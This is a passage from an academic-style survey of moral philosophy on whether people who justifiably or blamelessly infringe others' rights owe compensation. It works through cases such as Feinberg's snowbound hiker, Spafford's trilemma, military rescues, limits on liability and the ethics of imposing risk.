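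The poor hiker may still save herself, and afterwards she should pay only if she is ever able to. It is less clear what she owes if the cabin belongs to someone who has far more than his fair share. Steel's argument that it is unfair to leave a loss with the owner assumes "background distributive justice". In his comment on Weinrib, he compares an owner who keeps wealth that he should give up to someone who claims damages for lost earnings on which he would have evaded tax. In Steel's view, a person who has no moral title to his resources, and no intention of using them as justice requires, cannot reasonably insist that others restore them. He does not conclude that judges should act on this, since they would often be mistaken about what justice requires, and he rejects private enforcement altogether. So a hiker who correctly believes that the owner is unjustly rich may have a moral reason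 not to replace the chairs she burned, but she may not destroy more of his furniture when her life is not at risk.

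## The argument that a blameless infringer has no special duty to pay

All the explanations of the hiker's debt assume that she has one. Spafford argues that infringing a right does not by itself give anyone a special duty to pay. He therefore rejects the compensation thesis, the claim that the infringer, and nobody else, must make good at least part of the loss. He bases his case on people who infringe a right by mistake, rather than on the cabin, where most people are sure that the hiker should pay.

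### Two innocent mistakes

In one case, an unforeseeable computer glitch sends a friend an email from your account, asking her to do something and saying that she has your permission. Spafford does not say what the act is, so suppose she cuts down the walnut tree in your garden, which costs you $1,000. In the other, your identical twin is a notorious murderer who, without your knowledge, is on a killing spree. Your car breaks down, and you approach a stranger for help. He has seen your twin's picture on the news and knocks you unconscious before you can speak.

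Spafford thinks the friend and the stranger both wrong you but neither is to blame. He counts a person as blameless if the evidence she has, together with any she should have gathered, suggests that her act is permissible. The friend could have phoned you, but he thinks she was not negligent in trusting the email.

He uses these cases to set up a trilemma, three plausible claims that he thinks cannot all be true. For the friend, they are:

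1. She wrongs you by cutting down the tree, because you had a claim-right that she not do so.
2. Whoever infringes a claim-right has a unique duty to compensate the victim.
3. It would be unfair for a blameless person to bear the whole cost of her mistake, so no acceptable theory of rights requires this.

The first claim is hard to deny. Theories of consent disagree about whether a person consents by wanting something to happen or by communicating permission, but you did neither. A specificationist might say that your right to the tree has an exception for people who receive such an email. Spafford objects that the friend's act would then be permissible, whereas he thinks it was impermissible and she had no way of knowing this. The hiker's act is permissible, so an exception for blizzards at least gives the right result in that case.

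### Who should bear the loss?

In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Renée Jorgensen (2019) had already given a reason to reject the third claim. Someone has to bear the loss from an innocent mistake, and if people pay only for culpable mistakes, that will be the victim. She thinks this would be less fair than having the person who made the mistake pay, especially if that person gained by it and the victim did not.

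Jorgensen does not think the infringer must pay for every misunderstanding. If a stranger wanders into a silent auction and makes the hand signal for a bid, she has consented to bid, even if she did not know the convention. She therefore bears the cost of her error. But you gave no signal, so Jorgensen's reason for making the stranger pay does not apply to you.

She is particularly concerned about bad social conventions. In a society where men learn to hear a woman's "no" as an invitation to persuade her, women will repeatedly suffer from such mistakes. If they must also bear the losses, they are less secure than everyone else simply because others are prone to infringe their rights.

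Spafford replies that Jorgensen has overlooked that the loss can be shared. You and the friend could each bear $500. Suppose someone else then makes a similar mistake, which costs you another $1,000. If you bore both losses, you would be $2,000 worse off, and if each infringer paid for their own mistake, each would lose $1,000. Spafford would divide each loss equally among the three of you, leaving each about $667 worse off. You would then carry no special burden, although the second infringer would pay a third of the first loss, which he did not cause.

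These examples make the proposal look more moderate than it is. The compensation thesis requires only partial compensation, so if you and your friend are the only people in the world, as Spafford assumes for simplicity, her paying you $500 is compatible with it. The proposal conflicts with the thesis only when there are bystanders. According to Spafford, if n people are otherwise equally well off, each should bear x/n of a loss of x. In a village of 100 people, you would bear $10 of the $1,000 loss and everyone else, including your friend, would pay you $10. In a country of ten million, she would owe you a hundredth of a cent. It may be fair for her to pay only half, but it is much harder to believe that she should pay no more than a stranger who had nothing to do with the loss.

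For the same reason, the three claims are consistent as stated. The third is that the friend should not bear the *whole* cost, and the second requires her to pay only part of it. A defender of the thesis can accept all three and hold that the friend, and nobody else, owes you $500. Spafford needs his other argument, from luck egalitarianism, to show that she has no special duty at all.

Some people will think even $500 is too little. Steel writes in *Culpability and Compensation* that English law makes a person liable for trespass even if she reasonably believed the owner had consented, so the friend would have to pay for the tree. The stranger might not have to pay, because a reasonable belief that one is under attack may be a defence. Steel finds this hard to reconcile with making people pay for justified harm they do for their own benefit, as in Vincent.

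His argument about the chest containing £10,000 is that if you may impose a loss on an innocent attacker in self-defence, you may also impose it afterwards as compensation. This suggests that the stranger should pay too. Spafford answers that writers on self-defence usually discuss harms that cannot be divided, whereas money can be. But suppose you have two ways to defend yourself. One leaves the stranger with the whole loss of $1,000, and the other costs each of you $500. If you don't have to choose the second, then sharing a loss is not always the fairest division between two innocent people, even when it is possible.

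### Luck egalitarianism and the coyotes

Luck egalitarians believe that nobody should be worse off than others merely because of bad luck. In Spafford's formulation, a distribution is just if and only if every inequality corresponds to a "sanctionable" choice by the person who is worse off. A choice is sanctionable if the chooser loses her claim to have others make up the difference by making it, whether or not the choice is wrong.

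Spafford gives the example of a baby who is bitten by a coyote when left alone for a moment on a front step, and who grows up with pain that no treatment can relieve. She made no choice that could justify leaving her worse off than her neighbour, so the neighbour should transfer enough to her to make them equal. An adult who suffers the same injury while wrestling a coyote for fun has no such claim.

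Spafford explains the difference with an idea from Thaysen and Albertsen's *When Bad Things Happen to Good People* (2016). They hold people responsible for creating disadvantages but not for moving them from one person to another. In their main example, a brick is about to hit a pedestrian, and a passer-by pushes her out of the way and is hit instead. He chose to do this, but the brick would have hit someone anyway, so he did not create the disadvantage and should receive compensation. The wrestler did create hers, because nobody would have been hurt if she had left the coyote alone.

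Spafford thinks this account gives the wrong answer about a woman who is bitten by a coyote while running in a safe part of town. The coyote had just escaped from a zoo and would have bitten nobody if she had stayed at home, so in a sense she created the cost. Yet it seems unfair to leave her with all of it. He therefore adds that a choice is sanctionable only if the person is to blame for the cost, and she cannot be to blame for a cost she could not foresee.

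The friend who cut down your tree could not foresee the cost of her choice either. On Spafford's version of luck egalitarianism, she should therefore not end up worse off than anyone else because of it. The compensation thesis implies that she should end up worse off, because she alone has to pay you. Anyone who accepts the thesis must reject this version of luck egalitarianism, which Spafford considers a serious drawback.

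Libertarians already reject luck egalitarianism, as Spafford acknowledges, and others can accept a different version of it. The contradiction arises only if luck egalitarianism is a theory of what rights people have against one another. Thaysen and Albertsen treat distributive justice as one value among several, which gives us a reason that other reasons can outweigh. One could agree with them that an equal division would be better in one respect and still think that the friend should pay for your tree.

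The runner is also less like the friend than Spafford's argument requires. We feel sorry for the runner because she is left with an injury that was not her fault. In the tree case, you are the one left with a loss that was not your fault. Spafford considers a principle on which a person can lose her equal share either by creating foreseeable costs or by infringing someone's right, but he rejects it as arbitrary because it lets blamelessness protect the runner and not the friend. A defender of the thesis can answer that nobody had a right against the runner that she stay at home, whereas you had a right against the friend that she leave your tree alone. This will not persuade someone who doubts that infringements affect who should pay, but it is a reason for treating the cases differently.

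### Spafford's replies to six arguments

Spafford also considers six arguments in favour of the compensation thesis. One is that luck egalitarianism supports it. Luck egalitarians usually hold that gamblers should bear their own losses, and the friend gambled by relying on the email. Spafford answers that the same reasoning would imply that the runner should bear the whole cost of her bite. Another argument is that it is unfair for a right-holder to lose anything when someone infringes her right. He thinks this is much less convincing once we compare the right-holder losing half with a blameless person having to pay for everything.

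The third argument, a generalised version of Lomasky's, is that whoever gains from an infringement should bear its costs. Spafford points out that the infringer may not be the one who gains. The friend might have cut down the tree to please you and to give your neighbour more light.

He adds that in a just society the gains would not belong to the infringer alone. Suppose two people start out equal, and one blamelessly infringes the other's right, gaining $3,000 and costing the other $1,000. Luck egalitarians would use $1,000 of the gain to cover the victim's loss and split the remaining $2,000, leaving both people $1,000 better off, so the victim would need no further compensation. But hardly anyone shares profits like this. Spafford accepts that an infringer who kept her gains would have to transfer some to the victim, though he thinks this duty would come from luck egalitarianism. In practice,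 an infringer who profits may owe her victim even more than the compensation thesis requires.

Two further arguments concern what payment expresses or teaches. If the friend owes you nothing special, your right seems to make no difference, since you are treated just like the victim of an escaped coyote. And Jorgensen suggests that making people pay for mistakes based on bad conventions helps them see that the conventions are bad. Spafford replies to both that the friend should apologise. This would acknowledge your right, and she might learn more from apologising than from paying, because a proper apology, unlike payment, requires her to understand what she did wrong.

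This answer is reasonable in the case of the tree, which the friend should not have cut down. It works less well for the hiker, who has no mistake to understand and should do the same thing in another blizzard. If she owes the owner some acknowledgement of his right, replacing his chairs is a more natural way to give it than admitting an error.

Finally, Spafford criticises the continuity thesis, which Gardner illustrated with a passenger who forgets to pay her bus fare. Her reason to pay was to help keep the buses running, and afterwards she has the same reason to post a cheque. Spafford objects that some duties may be based on reasons that no later payment could serve. He also points out that the other passengers have the same reason to keep the buses running, and a cheque from any of them would do just as well. So the reason does not explain why the passenger who forgot to pay should be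 the one to send it. It would be circular to reply that she has a special reason because she broke her duty, since that is what the argument was supposed to prove.

This objection does not apply to the cabin. If it did, the continuity thesis could not explain why the hiker must replace the chairs and the neighbours need not. The passengers all have a reason to bring about the same result, whereas the hiker's reason was that *she* not make the owner worse off. The neighbours each had a corresponding reason, but they had already complied with it. Similarly, Steel says that someone who damages another person's car to save his own life has a reason to compensate the owner that a bystander lacks.

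This reply assumes that we have a stronger reason not to cause harm than to prevent it. People usually accept this assumption for reasons unrelated to compensation, so the reply is not circular, but the assumption is controversial. The legal philosopher Adam Slavny relies on it in his book *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation* (2023), even for harm a person causes by moving involuntarily. *Making Up for What?*, a review of the book, finds the assumption dubious in general and especially so for involuntary movements. Breaking a window and lighting a fire are voluntary, so only the general doubt applies to them.

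### What the argument implies about the hiker

The hiker knows that the cabin belongs to someone else, that he has not invited her in, and that he will come back to a broken window and no chairs. Steel distinguishes harm like hers, which is permissible given the facts, from harm that is permissible only given the available evidence. The friend can object that nothing warned her of the cost, so it was simply bad luck. The hiker had bad luck with the weather, but the owner's loss of his chairs was not bad luck, because she burnt them knowingly.

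If each had known in advance what she would have to pay, the friend would have put down her saw, but the hiker would gladly have agreed to pay $1,000 to stay alive. It does not seem unfair to make the hiker pay the full amount, so the third claim of the trilemma is not plausible in her case.

The implications of Spafford's luck egalitarian principle are less clear. He formulates the condition for losing one's equal share in two ways, which give the same result for the friend but different results for the hiker. On the first, a person can lose her share only if she could foresee that her act would create costs. The hiker could foresee this, so the condition leaves open whether she owes the whole $1,000. On the second, she must also be to blame for the costs. The hiker is not, so she should bear no more of them than anyone else, which would be $500 if she and the owner were the only two people.

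Spafford prefers the blame condition because he thinks it gives a more unified explanation, but he says his argument needs only foreseeability. The runner is excused because she could not have foreseen the coyote, so her case supports only the weaker foreseeability condition. Spafford therefore gives us little reason to reduce what the hiker owes.

Thaysen and Albertsen's distinction gives a better reason to reduce it. The hiker would have died if she had stayed outside, so somebody was going to lose something either way. By breaking in, she replaced a very large loss to herself with a much smaller one to the owner. In their terms, she arguably moved a disadvantage rather than creating one. But she would be responsible for any unnecessary damage, as they say of rescuers who choose a needlessly harmful method. If she burnt a $2,000 chair when $50 worth of old pallets would have kept her just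 as warm, she created $1,950 of the loss. If she had set out despite a storm warning, she would have created all of it.

On this view, her debt depends a great deal on whether she should have gone hiking and very little on whose furniture she burnt. That seems wrong, but Thaysen and Albertsen can avoid it. They say that redirecting the falling brick from one innocent person to another would be wrong for reasons unrelated to distributive justice. If such reasons determine whether we may shift a loss onto somebody else, they may also determine whether we must pay for it afterwards.

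### What a defender can concede

The compensation thesis covers every infringement that causes a loss. If the friend has no special duty to pay you, the thesis is false as stated, even if the hiker must pay in full. A defender could reasonably give it up and keep a narrower one that covers only people who knowingly infringe a right.

Spafford reads Thomson as already exempting blameless infringers, and complains that she gives no principled reason for this. But Thomson thought the people who took the drug from the locked box should pay even though they were blameless, so she cannot have meant to exempt everyone who is not at fault.

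*Responsibility and Compensation Rights* develops a more careful view, on which someone who knowingly violates a right owes compensation for all the resulting harm. Someone whose intrusion was not wrong, or who could not reasonably have known that it was, owes compensation only for harm she is responsible for, which excludes harm she could not have foreseen. Suppose the owner had sewn $20,000 in cash into the cushion of a chair that the hiker burnt. She would owe him for the chair but not for the cash, while a burglar who burnt the same chair would owe him for both. The friend knew that the tree would fall but could not have known that this would harm you, so she would presumably owe you nothing.

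Slavny recognises several grounds for compensation, which gives a defender another way to treat the hiker and the friend differently. One ground is having caused harm, even without fault, and this is the most relevant to the friend. The hiker's debt can also rest on two others: her act was permissible only on condition that she pay for the damage, and she was the one who benefited. A defender could therefore agree with Spafford that merely causing harm does not create a special duty, and still say that the hiker has one.

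This concession makes it harder to use the debt as evidence of the right. If the friend and the hiker both infringed a right but only the hiker owes the full amount, the infringement alone cannot explain her debt. What she knew and what she gained must matter too, and Steel's fair-payment account already relies on her having acted for her own sake. An infringement theorist can say that these conditions create a debt only when a right has also been infringed, but must then show that they would not be enough without the infringement.

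## Who pays, how much, and what happens when money cannot repair the loss

Suppose the cabin's owner has lost $1,000, counting $200 for the window, $150 for the food and $650 for the furniture. He might seek payment from the person who broke in, the person whose life the break-in saved, or the public. If the hiker broke in to save herself, she both caused the damage and benefited from it, so there is little reason to charge the public unless one thinks, like Spafford, that everyone should share equally in losses for which nobody is to blame.

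Now suppose a passer-by broke in to save a stranger he had found unconscious in the snow. Thomson would charge the passer-by at least part of the $1,000, while Steel would charge the stranger. In *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) discusses similar cases in which a runaway trolley will kill a dozen people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will sever a woman's arm. If the dozen turn it themselves by throwing a rock at the switch, he thinks they owe her compensation, as long as the cost to them is not disproportionate. If a bodyguard they hired pulls the switch for them, they share the debt with him, because they authorised what he did. He leaves open who owes it if the person who pulls the switch is an unrelated bystander, like the passer-by at the cabin.

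Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation*, argues that the people saved have a special duty to the victim, which neither fairness nor the principle that beneficiaries should pay adequately explains. She thinks it is a duty to alleviate the victim's harm, and that it is particularly stringent because the victim and the people saved have a "morally tragic relationship". This explanation fits the trolley case, where one woman loses her arm so that others can live. It fits the cabin case less well, because owing a man for his chairs is not tragic, but the stranger should presumably still pay for them.

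Bazargan-Forward discusses a problem related to the case where the stranger cannot be found or has no money. In his example, an attacker will kill you unless you throw a grenade, which will also injure a bystander. He thinks you may throw it, but that the attacker should compensate the bystander because the attacker culpably created the situation. On his view, if the attacker has no money, you should pay, since you injured the bystander to save yourself. If the attacker has money but refuses to pay, you should still compensate the bystander, and you can then claim that amount from the attacker. So a hiker who breaks into the cabin to escape a kidnapper should first ask the kidnapper to pay for the damage, and pay for it herself if he does not.

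The passer-by did the damage but gained nothing, so Bazargan-Forward's reason for making you pay only partly applies to him. Charging him $1,000 for saving a life might also discourage the next passer-by from helping. This is the best case for charging the public. A town of 10,000 people could cover the bill for ten cents each, and any of them might one day be the person in the snow. That is a reason to set up a fund, as towns set up mountain rescue teams, but it does not show that the public already owes the owner anything. Without a fund, it seems better for the passer-by to pay part of the bill than for the owner to bear all of it.

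Finally, suppose the person in the snow was the owner's own six-year-old son. It would be strange for the owner to bill anyone for the damage. He had a duty to save his son, and fulfilling it would have meant losing the same furniture. Most fathers would also have consented to the break-in, but consent can't be the whole explanation, because a father who would have refused has no better claim. If he owned the cabin jointly with his sister, though, she has lost $500 and could reasonably ask him for it.

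### People whom a harmful rescue leaves better off

The break-in cost the father $1,000 but saved his child, so it left him much better off. Eggert argues in her 2024 article that people can have a claim to compensation even when the act that harmed them also left them better off. If she is right, the benefit alone doesn't explain why the father has no claim.

Eggert's subject is harm that people cause when they have a lesser-evil justification. According to *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (Gordon-Solmon and Pummer 2022), someone has such a justification if the harm she can prevent is great enough compared with the stringency of the rights she must contravene. Eggert's main example is military rescue. Suppose a militia surrounds a town and begins to kill everyone in it. Foreign troops drive the militia out, but one of their shells costs a woman called Mina her leg. Without the rescue, she would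 have died.

An obvious objection is that compensation makes up for a loss, and Mina has lost nothing overall. Let her well-being be 0 if she dies, 60 if she survives with one leg and 100 if she survives unharmed. She would have died without the rescue, so she has gained 60. We seem to think this way about some rescuers. A nurse who restarts a man's heart may break his ribs with chest compressions, but nobody thinks she owes him compensation.

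But whether Mina has lost anything depends on which act we imagine not happening. The troops fired hundreds of shells, and the one that hit her may have been aimed at a gun on the far side of town. If they had fired every shell except that one, she would have survived with both legs. By that comparison, her loss is 40, even on the ordinary way of measuring loss. So Eggert's claim is easy to accept whenever we can separate the part of the rescue that harmed the victim from the part that saved her.

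Mina's claim is harder to accept if the same shell took her leg and saved her life, since this is more like the case of the ribs. But the nurse acted only for her patient's sake, whereas if the troops shelled the town to avoid the danger of going in on foot, Mina lost her leg partly for their safety. Eggert notes that some writers think soldiers in a humanitarian war may shift harm from themselves to the people they are rescuing, and she expects these writers to be especially sceptical of Mina's claim. But permission to shift the harm does not settle who should pay for it, just as the hiker's permission to burn the chairs does not settle who should pay for them.

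Eggert also points out that some victims of a justified rescue gain nothing from it. The harm is justified because it is the lesser evil overall, even though it may not be the lesser evil for each person. A farmer whom the militia would have left alone is worse off if another shell kills his cattle.

### What would have happened and what ought to have happened

We measure a loss by comparing the victim's situation with a baseline, ordinarily what would have happened without the harmful act. Eggert thinks that in some cases we should instead use a "deontic" baseline, which depends on what agents ought to have done.

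Theft shows why someone might want this second baseline. A pickpocket takes $100 from you and then proves that his partner, a step behind him, would otherwise have taken it. On the ordinary baseline, he has cost you nothing. But both thieves ought to have left your wallet alone, and compared with that you have lost $100. (A company that defended building a dangerous AI system by saying that a competitor would have built it anyway would be making a similar excuse.)

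The deontic baseline is harder to apply to justified harm, because the troops did nothing they ought not to have done. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer defend the orthodox view that a lesser-evil justification usually permits people to act without requiring them to. They are replying to Helen Frowe, who thinks that people must almost always act on such a justification. If Frowe is right, and the troops could not have carried out the rescue without harming Mina, they ought to have done exactly what they did, so she has lost nothing relative to the baseline. If the orthodox view is right, the troops were also permitted to stay at home, in which case she would have died. Under either view, there is no baseline based on the troops' own duties on which Mina keeps her leg.

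We get one by considering the militia instead. The militia ought not to have attacked the town, and if it had not, Mina would be at 100. So she has lost 40 and has a claim against the militia for it. This result is sensible, but it does not show that the troops, or the country that sent them, owe her anything.

The cabin presents the same difficulty. If the hiker ought to have broken in and burnt the furniture, then the owner is no worse off than if she had done what she ought. Saying that she ought to have broken in *and paid* doesn't help us find out whether she owes payment, because that baseline already includes it. A better baseline for justified infringements is what would have happened if nobody had infringed the victim's rights. On this baseline, the owner loses $1,000, the pickpocket's victim loses $100 and Mina loses 40. But specificationists cannot use it for the owner, because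 they think he had no right against the hiker during the blizzard.

This baseline also does not settle who should pay. Eggert's third claim is that the duty to compensate need not fall on the people who caused the harm, so Mina may be owed compensation even if the troops owe her nothing. In practice, though, the duty may then fall on nobody. Bazargan-Forward's reasoning implies that the militia should pay first, but a defeated militia is unlikely to have much money. He would next turn to a state that had injured civilians while defending itself, but the rescuers were defending other people. If the people they saved should pay, the bill goes to the other survivors. If Mina's loss were $50,000 and there were a thousand survivors, including her, each would bear $50. This is affordable, but it seems wrong to charge people for having survived an attempted massacre.

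A more attractive answer is that the many countries with a reason to save the town should all contribute, since the one that sent troops acted partly on behalf of the others. As with the town's rescue fund, this requires an institution to divide the cost and collect the money. Until there is one, Mina will probably have to ask the country that sent the troops for compensation.

Bazargan-Forward thinks that a harm is harder to justify if we can foresee a culpable refusal to pay compensation for it. He imagines a trolley that will sever the arms of a dozen people unless a penniless bystander turns it towards one woman, who will then lose hers. In one version the dozen are too poor to compensate her, and in the other they could easily do so but will refuse. He thinks turning the trolley is harder to justify in the second version, because refusing to pay treats her as disposable. Yet she suffers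 the same injury and receives no money in both versions, and the bystander is not the one refusing. The argument is more convincing about a state that goes to war with no intention of compensating the civilians it injures, since the same agent then does the harm and refuses to pay. Even there, he does not think a refusal always makes the harm impermissible. For example, the bystander may still turn the trolley to save a dozen lives if doing so would sever only half of someone's little finger.

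### Limits on the amount

Even if the hiker clearly should pay, she may not have to pay the full $1,000 if doing so would ruin her. Karhu, in *Proportionality in the Liability to Compensate*, imagines that you are at fault for breaking someone's mailbox and can pay for it only by selling a kidney. On what he calls the stringent view, you must sell it, because a person who has done harm must always compensate the victim in full if he can. Some defenders of this view, including Peter Vallentyne, add that other people may then have to compensate you for your bad luck. Karhu answers that you would still have to sell the kidney even if they never compensated you. Similarly, if you steal a car and somebody else steals yours, you must return the first car even if you never get your own back.

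Karhu also rejects the lenient view that nobody has to give up more than the victim receives. If a wrongdoer has to pay $100 in bank fees to send his victim $1,000, he should pay the $1,100. It is less clear whether he should pay if it would cost him $10,000 to get $1,000 to her.

Karhu sets the limit on compensation by comparing it with self-defence. He argues that a person may have to bear as great a burden to make good an injury as her victim could permissibly have imposed on her to prevent it, but no greater. Suppose you may break one of a man's legs, but not both, to stop him from breaking your wrist. If he breaks your wrist, he may have to bear a burden equivalent to one broken leg to compensate you, but not one equivalent to two.

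The cabin looks like a counterexample because the owner may not keep the hiker out but may charge her afterwards. Karhu replies that keeping her out would kill her, whereas the bill costs her $1,000, so we should instead compare the bill with charging her the same amount in advance. He suggests that if hikers on the mountain always carried credit cards, the owner could fit a card reader to the door and charge them for the damage they were about to do.

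This answers the counterexample well, but it is not an independent argument for the debt, because the card reader seems acceptable only if we already think the hiker should pay. The door would also have to open if her bank declined the card.

Karhu is mainly concerned with wrongdoers. Many people think we may do less harm in self-defence to an innocent person than to a malicious one. If they are right, Karhu's comparison gives the hiker a lower limit than a burglar. Both would ordinarily owe the same $1,000. But if getting the money to the owner would cost either of them $10,000, the burglar might have to bear that cost and the hiker probably would not.

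The option of partial payment can also lower the limit. Suppose you can give your victim 10 units of well-being by losing 40 yourself, or 9 units by losing only 10. Karhu thinks you may be liable to provide only the 9. If $650 would buy chairs almost as good as the cabin's old ones, and a joiner would charge $5,000 for exact copies, the hiker may buy the ordinary chairs. Karhu also suggests that people may sometimes pay less than full compensation because paying more would leave them very badly off, even if the victim would gain every dollar they lose. A hiker for whom $1,000 is two months' rent might therefore owe less than $1,000 to an owner with three houses.

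Vallentyne would limit which losses must be compensated. On the view he develops in *Responsibility and Compensation Rights*, the hiker owes the full $1,000 because she could foresee all of that damage, but she owes nothing for cash hidden in a cushion. The owner has little cause to complain, because he knew about the cash and could have kept it somewhere safer.

The owner has more cause to complain if neither he nor the hiker could have foreseen the loss. Suppose a bat with a rare disease comes in through the broken window and infects the owner's dogs, and the vet's bill is $3,000. Vallentyne's position leaves the owner to pay this bill, even though the hiker broke the window to save her own life. If compensation is a fair payment for using another person's property in a harmful way, as Steel believes, it is not obvious why it should cover only the harm she could foresee. Vallentyne, who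 does not claim to give a full defence of his position, would need to explain why the owner should bear the loss when he could not foresee it either and only the hiker gained from the break-in.

Gross (2024), in *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*, thinks that the duty to compensate depends on the extent of the wrongdoing, so it is weaker for justified harm than for excused harm, and weaker for excused than for negligent harm. This may be right about a ruinous bill or the sick dogs, but it is less plausible about ordinary losses, because the furniture costs $650 to replace whether a hiker or a burglar burnt it. The burglar also deserves punishment and owes an apology, but that is no reason for the hiker to pay less for the furniture.

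### The child on the tank

Feinberg borrows a case from Thomson in which the loss is a life. An attacker is driving a tank at you, intending to kill you, and has tied a child to the front of it. You have nowhere to hide, but you have an antitank gun, and you fire it, killing them both. Feinberg thinks self-defence presumably justifies your firing the gun. He thinks you have no duty to compensate the attacker, but you have a strong obligation to "set things straight somehow" with the child's parents.

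He attributes the difference to their rights. If the attacker's right to life did not cover a situation in which he was trying to kill you, he had no claim that you not fire. The child had done nothing to lose her protection, so you infringed her right even if you were justified. Thomson says that if she killed innocent people who threatened her life, she would owe them compensation because she had taken their lives to save her own. Her reason includes her own gain as well as their loss.

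The tank example is weaker evidence than the cabin example, because it is much less clear that you may kill an innocent child to save only yourself. If you may not, you might owe her parents something simply because you acted wrongly. We can avoid this doubt by supposing that the tank is about to fire on a school with fifty children inside. You then have a far better justification, and something still seems due to the parents. By Bazargan-Forward's reasoning, the attacker's estate should pay first, since he tied their daughter to the tank.

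But according to the compensation thesis, you owe compensation to the person whose right you infringed, and that person is the dead child, not her parents.

In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu examines this problem for wrongful killings. If Jones breaks Smith's finger, he must compensate Smith. If he kills Smith, there is nobody left to compensate, so he seems able to reduce what he owes by committing a worse crime. Smith's relatives may have claims of their own if the killing harmed them, but Smith may have no relatives. Karhu concludes that a wrongdoer has a duty to do good in the world in proportion to the harm he cannot compensate his victim for. Jones might, for instance, have to spend several years volunteering to help people in need. Karhu's reason is that a person who wrongfully makes the world worse should restore the value he has removed.

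This reasoning is hard to extend to justified killings. If you destroy the tank outside the school, you kill one innocent child and save fifty, so you have not made the world worse, let alone wrongfully. Suppose the child on the tank was an orphan with no relatives. You would then seem to owe nothing for her death, although you would owe $200 to anyone whose window the explosion broke, which is very hard to believe.

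Perhaps we can still do something for the dead by satisfying interests they had in what would happen after their deaths. If the orphan had wanted someone to look after her dog, you could do that for her sake. Karhu accepts that this may be possible, but doubts that it could make up for the loss of decades of happy life. He also thinks that most of people's interests in the future require them to be alive, which must be especially true of a small child.

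### Payments to relatives

The parents' case is easier, because they have suffered losses of their own. In *Defensive and Remedial Liability*, Steel distinguishes three aims a compensatory payment can have. It may prevent or reduce further harm, for instance by funding treatment that will stop an injured leg from becoming arthritic. It may counterbalance a harm that nothing can undo, by making the victim's life better in other ways. Or it may express that someone suffered a wrong. For example, English courts award substantial damages to someone who was wrongfully spat on, even if it left him no worse off.

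Suppose you pay the parents $100,000, and they spend $8,000 on the funeral and $12,000 on counselling and time off work. That $20,000 compensates them in the ordinary sense, and some of the rest may counterbalance a little of their grief. None of it makes up for what their daughter lost. With respect to her, you can only use the payment to acknowledge that she had a right to life and that you infringed it.

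If the parents had abandoned her at birth and did not grieve for her, they would have no loss for you to compensate. You would still have reason to acknowledge what you did to her, but giving them money would be an odd way to do it. It would make more sense to give the money to the aunt who brought her up or, if there was no such person, to a cause connected with her life.

Whether anyone may enforce a payment also depends on its aim. Steel notes that gratitude can give a person a duty to compensate that nobody may force her to carry out, because forced gratitude has little or no value. The same may be true of a payment that only expresses regret. But the money for the funeral and the counselling is just as useful to the parents if a court makes you pay it.

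Gross reports that the United States and its allies made "condolence" payments of $2,500 to $5,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan for each civilian death, injury or loss of property they caused, while carefully avoiding any admission of liability. Because the same narrow range covered a dead child and damaged property, the amount did not measure the loss, and an army that denies liability is hardly acknowledging a right. One purpose of the payments was to keep local people from supporting the insurgents, and Gross observes that this reason for paying disappears wherever payments would win no support.

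He contrasts this with a 2008 case in which German soldiers killed a woman and two children whose vehicle had not stopped at a checkpoint in Afghanistan. Gross regards the killings as excusable rather than justified. The soldiers themselves petitioned for and obtained a sizeable payment to the families. The payment could not compensate the woman or the children, but it is much closer to what Feinberg meant by setting things straight.

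## Is anything owed for a risk that never turns into harm?

Feinberg's hiker keeps a fire burning in a wooden cabin for three days. Suppose the cabin is worth $200,000 and the fire has one chance in a thousand of burning it down. The cabin survives, and she later pays the owner $1,000 for the window, the food and the furniture. He could still complain that she put his cabin at risk, and he might ask for another $200, the expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $200,000.

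The cabin owner can base this claim only on the risk itself. The cabin is still standing, and he didn't worry, because he didn't know she was there. Philosophers call a risk "pure" when, as here, it never leads to the harm and the person who bears it doesn't know about it. Fennell (2007) notes in *Property and Half-Torts* that the idea that a tort can be split into a risk and a harm underlies a great deal of legal scholarship. Courts, however, normally award damages only for the harm. The compensation thesis would give the owner his $200 if he had a right that she not endanger the cabin and if bearing the risk was a loss to him, but both conditions are disputed.

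### A right against risk

The case for a right against risk imposition is easiest to see in Russian roulette. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, observes that this has the usual marks of an infringed right. No amount of amusement could justify it, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could punish the man. But he did the sleeper no harm, so a right not to be harmed does not explain any of this.

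In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) concludes that each of us has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us, which he calls the Risk Thesis. The obvious objection is that driving to work and frying an egg both put other people at some risk, so the thesis implies that nearly everyone infringes nearly everyone else's rights several times a day.

McCarthy accepts this but denies that it matters, because he thinks, like Thomson, that infringing a right is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm. The driver's pleasure is enough to justify a drive in the country that gives someone by the road a one-in-a-million chance of death. Speeding needs a stronger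 justification, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent imposes so great a burden that normally no benefit would justify it.

Smith finds it "jarring" that wanting toast could outweigh a right. One can agree with Thomson that rights are not absolute and still think that infringing one takes a stronger justification than that. McCarthy suspects that this discomfort is left over from the belief that rights are absolute. He may be right, but if infringements are this common and this trivial, then we learn very little about what the hiker owes from the fact that she infringed a right by lighting the fire.

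A natural compromise is that people have a right only against high risks. Thomson considered this High-Risk Thesis and rejected it, and McCarthy also argues against it. In his example, a man named Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will face a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people will each face a one-in-a-million risk. If only the one-in-100,000 risk counts as high, using the pond infringes a right and using the river infringes none, although the river is far more dangerous. If the million risks are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that the chemical in the river kills somebody.

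Russian roulette is a problem for both versions. Someone who plays it on another person with one bullet in a million chambers imposes no more risk than the Sunday driver, yet most people think he may not do it for fun. McCarthy suggests that the two differ because the player intends the risk, while the driver only foresees it. Smith replies with a case in which a man's toaster is broken and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays a round of low-risk roulette on his neighbour. The man wants only the toast, but it would still be outrageous for him to accept.

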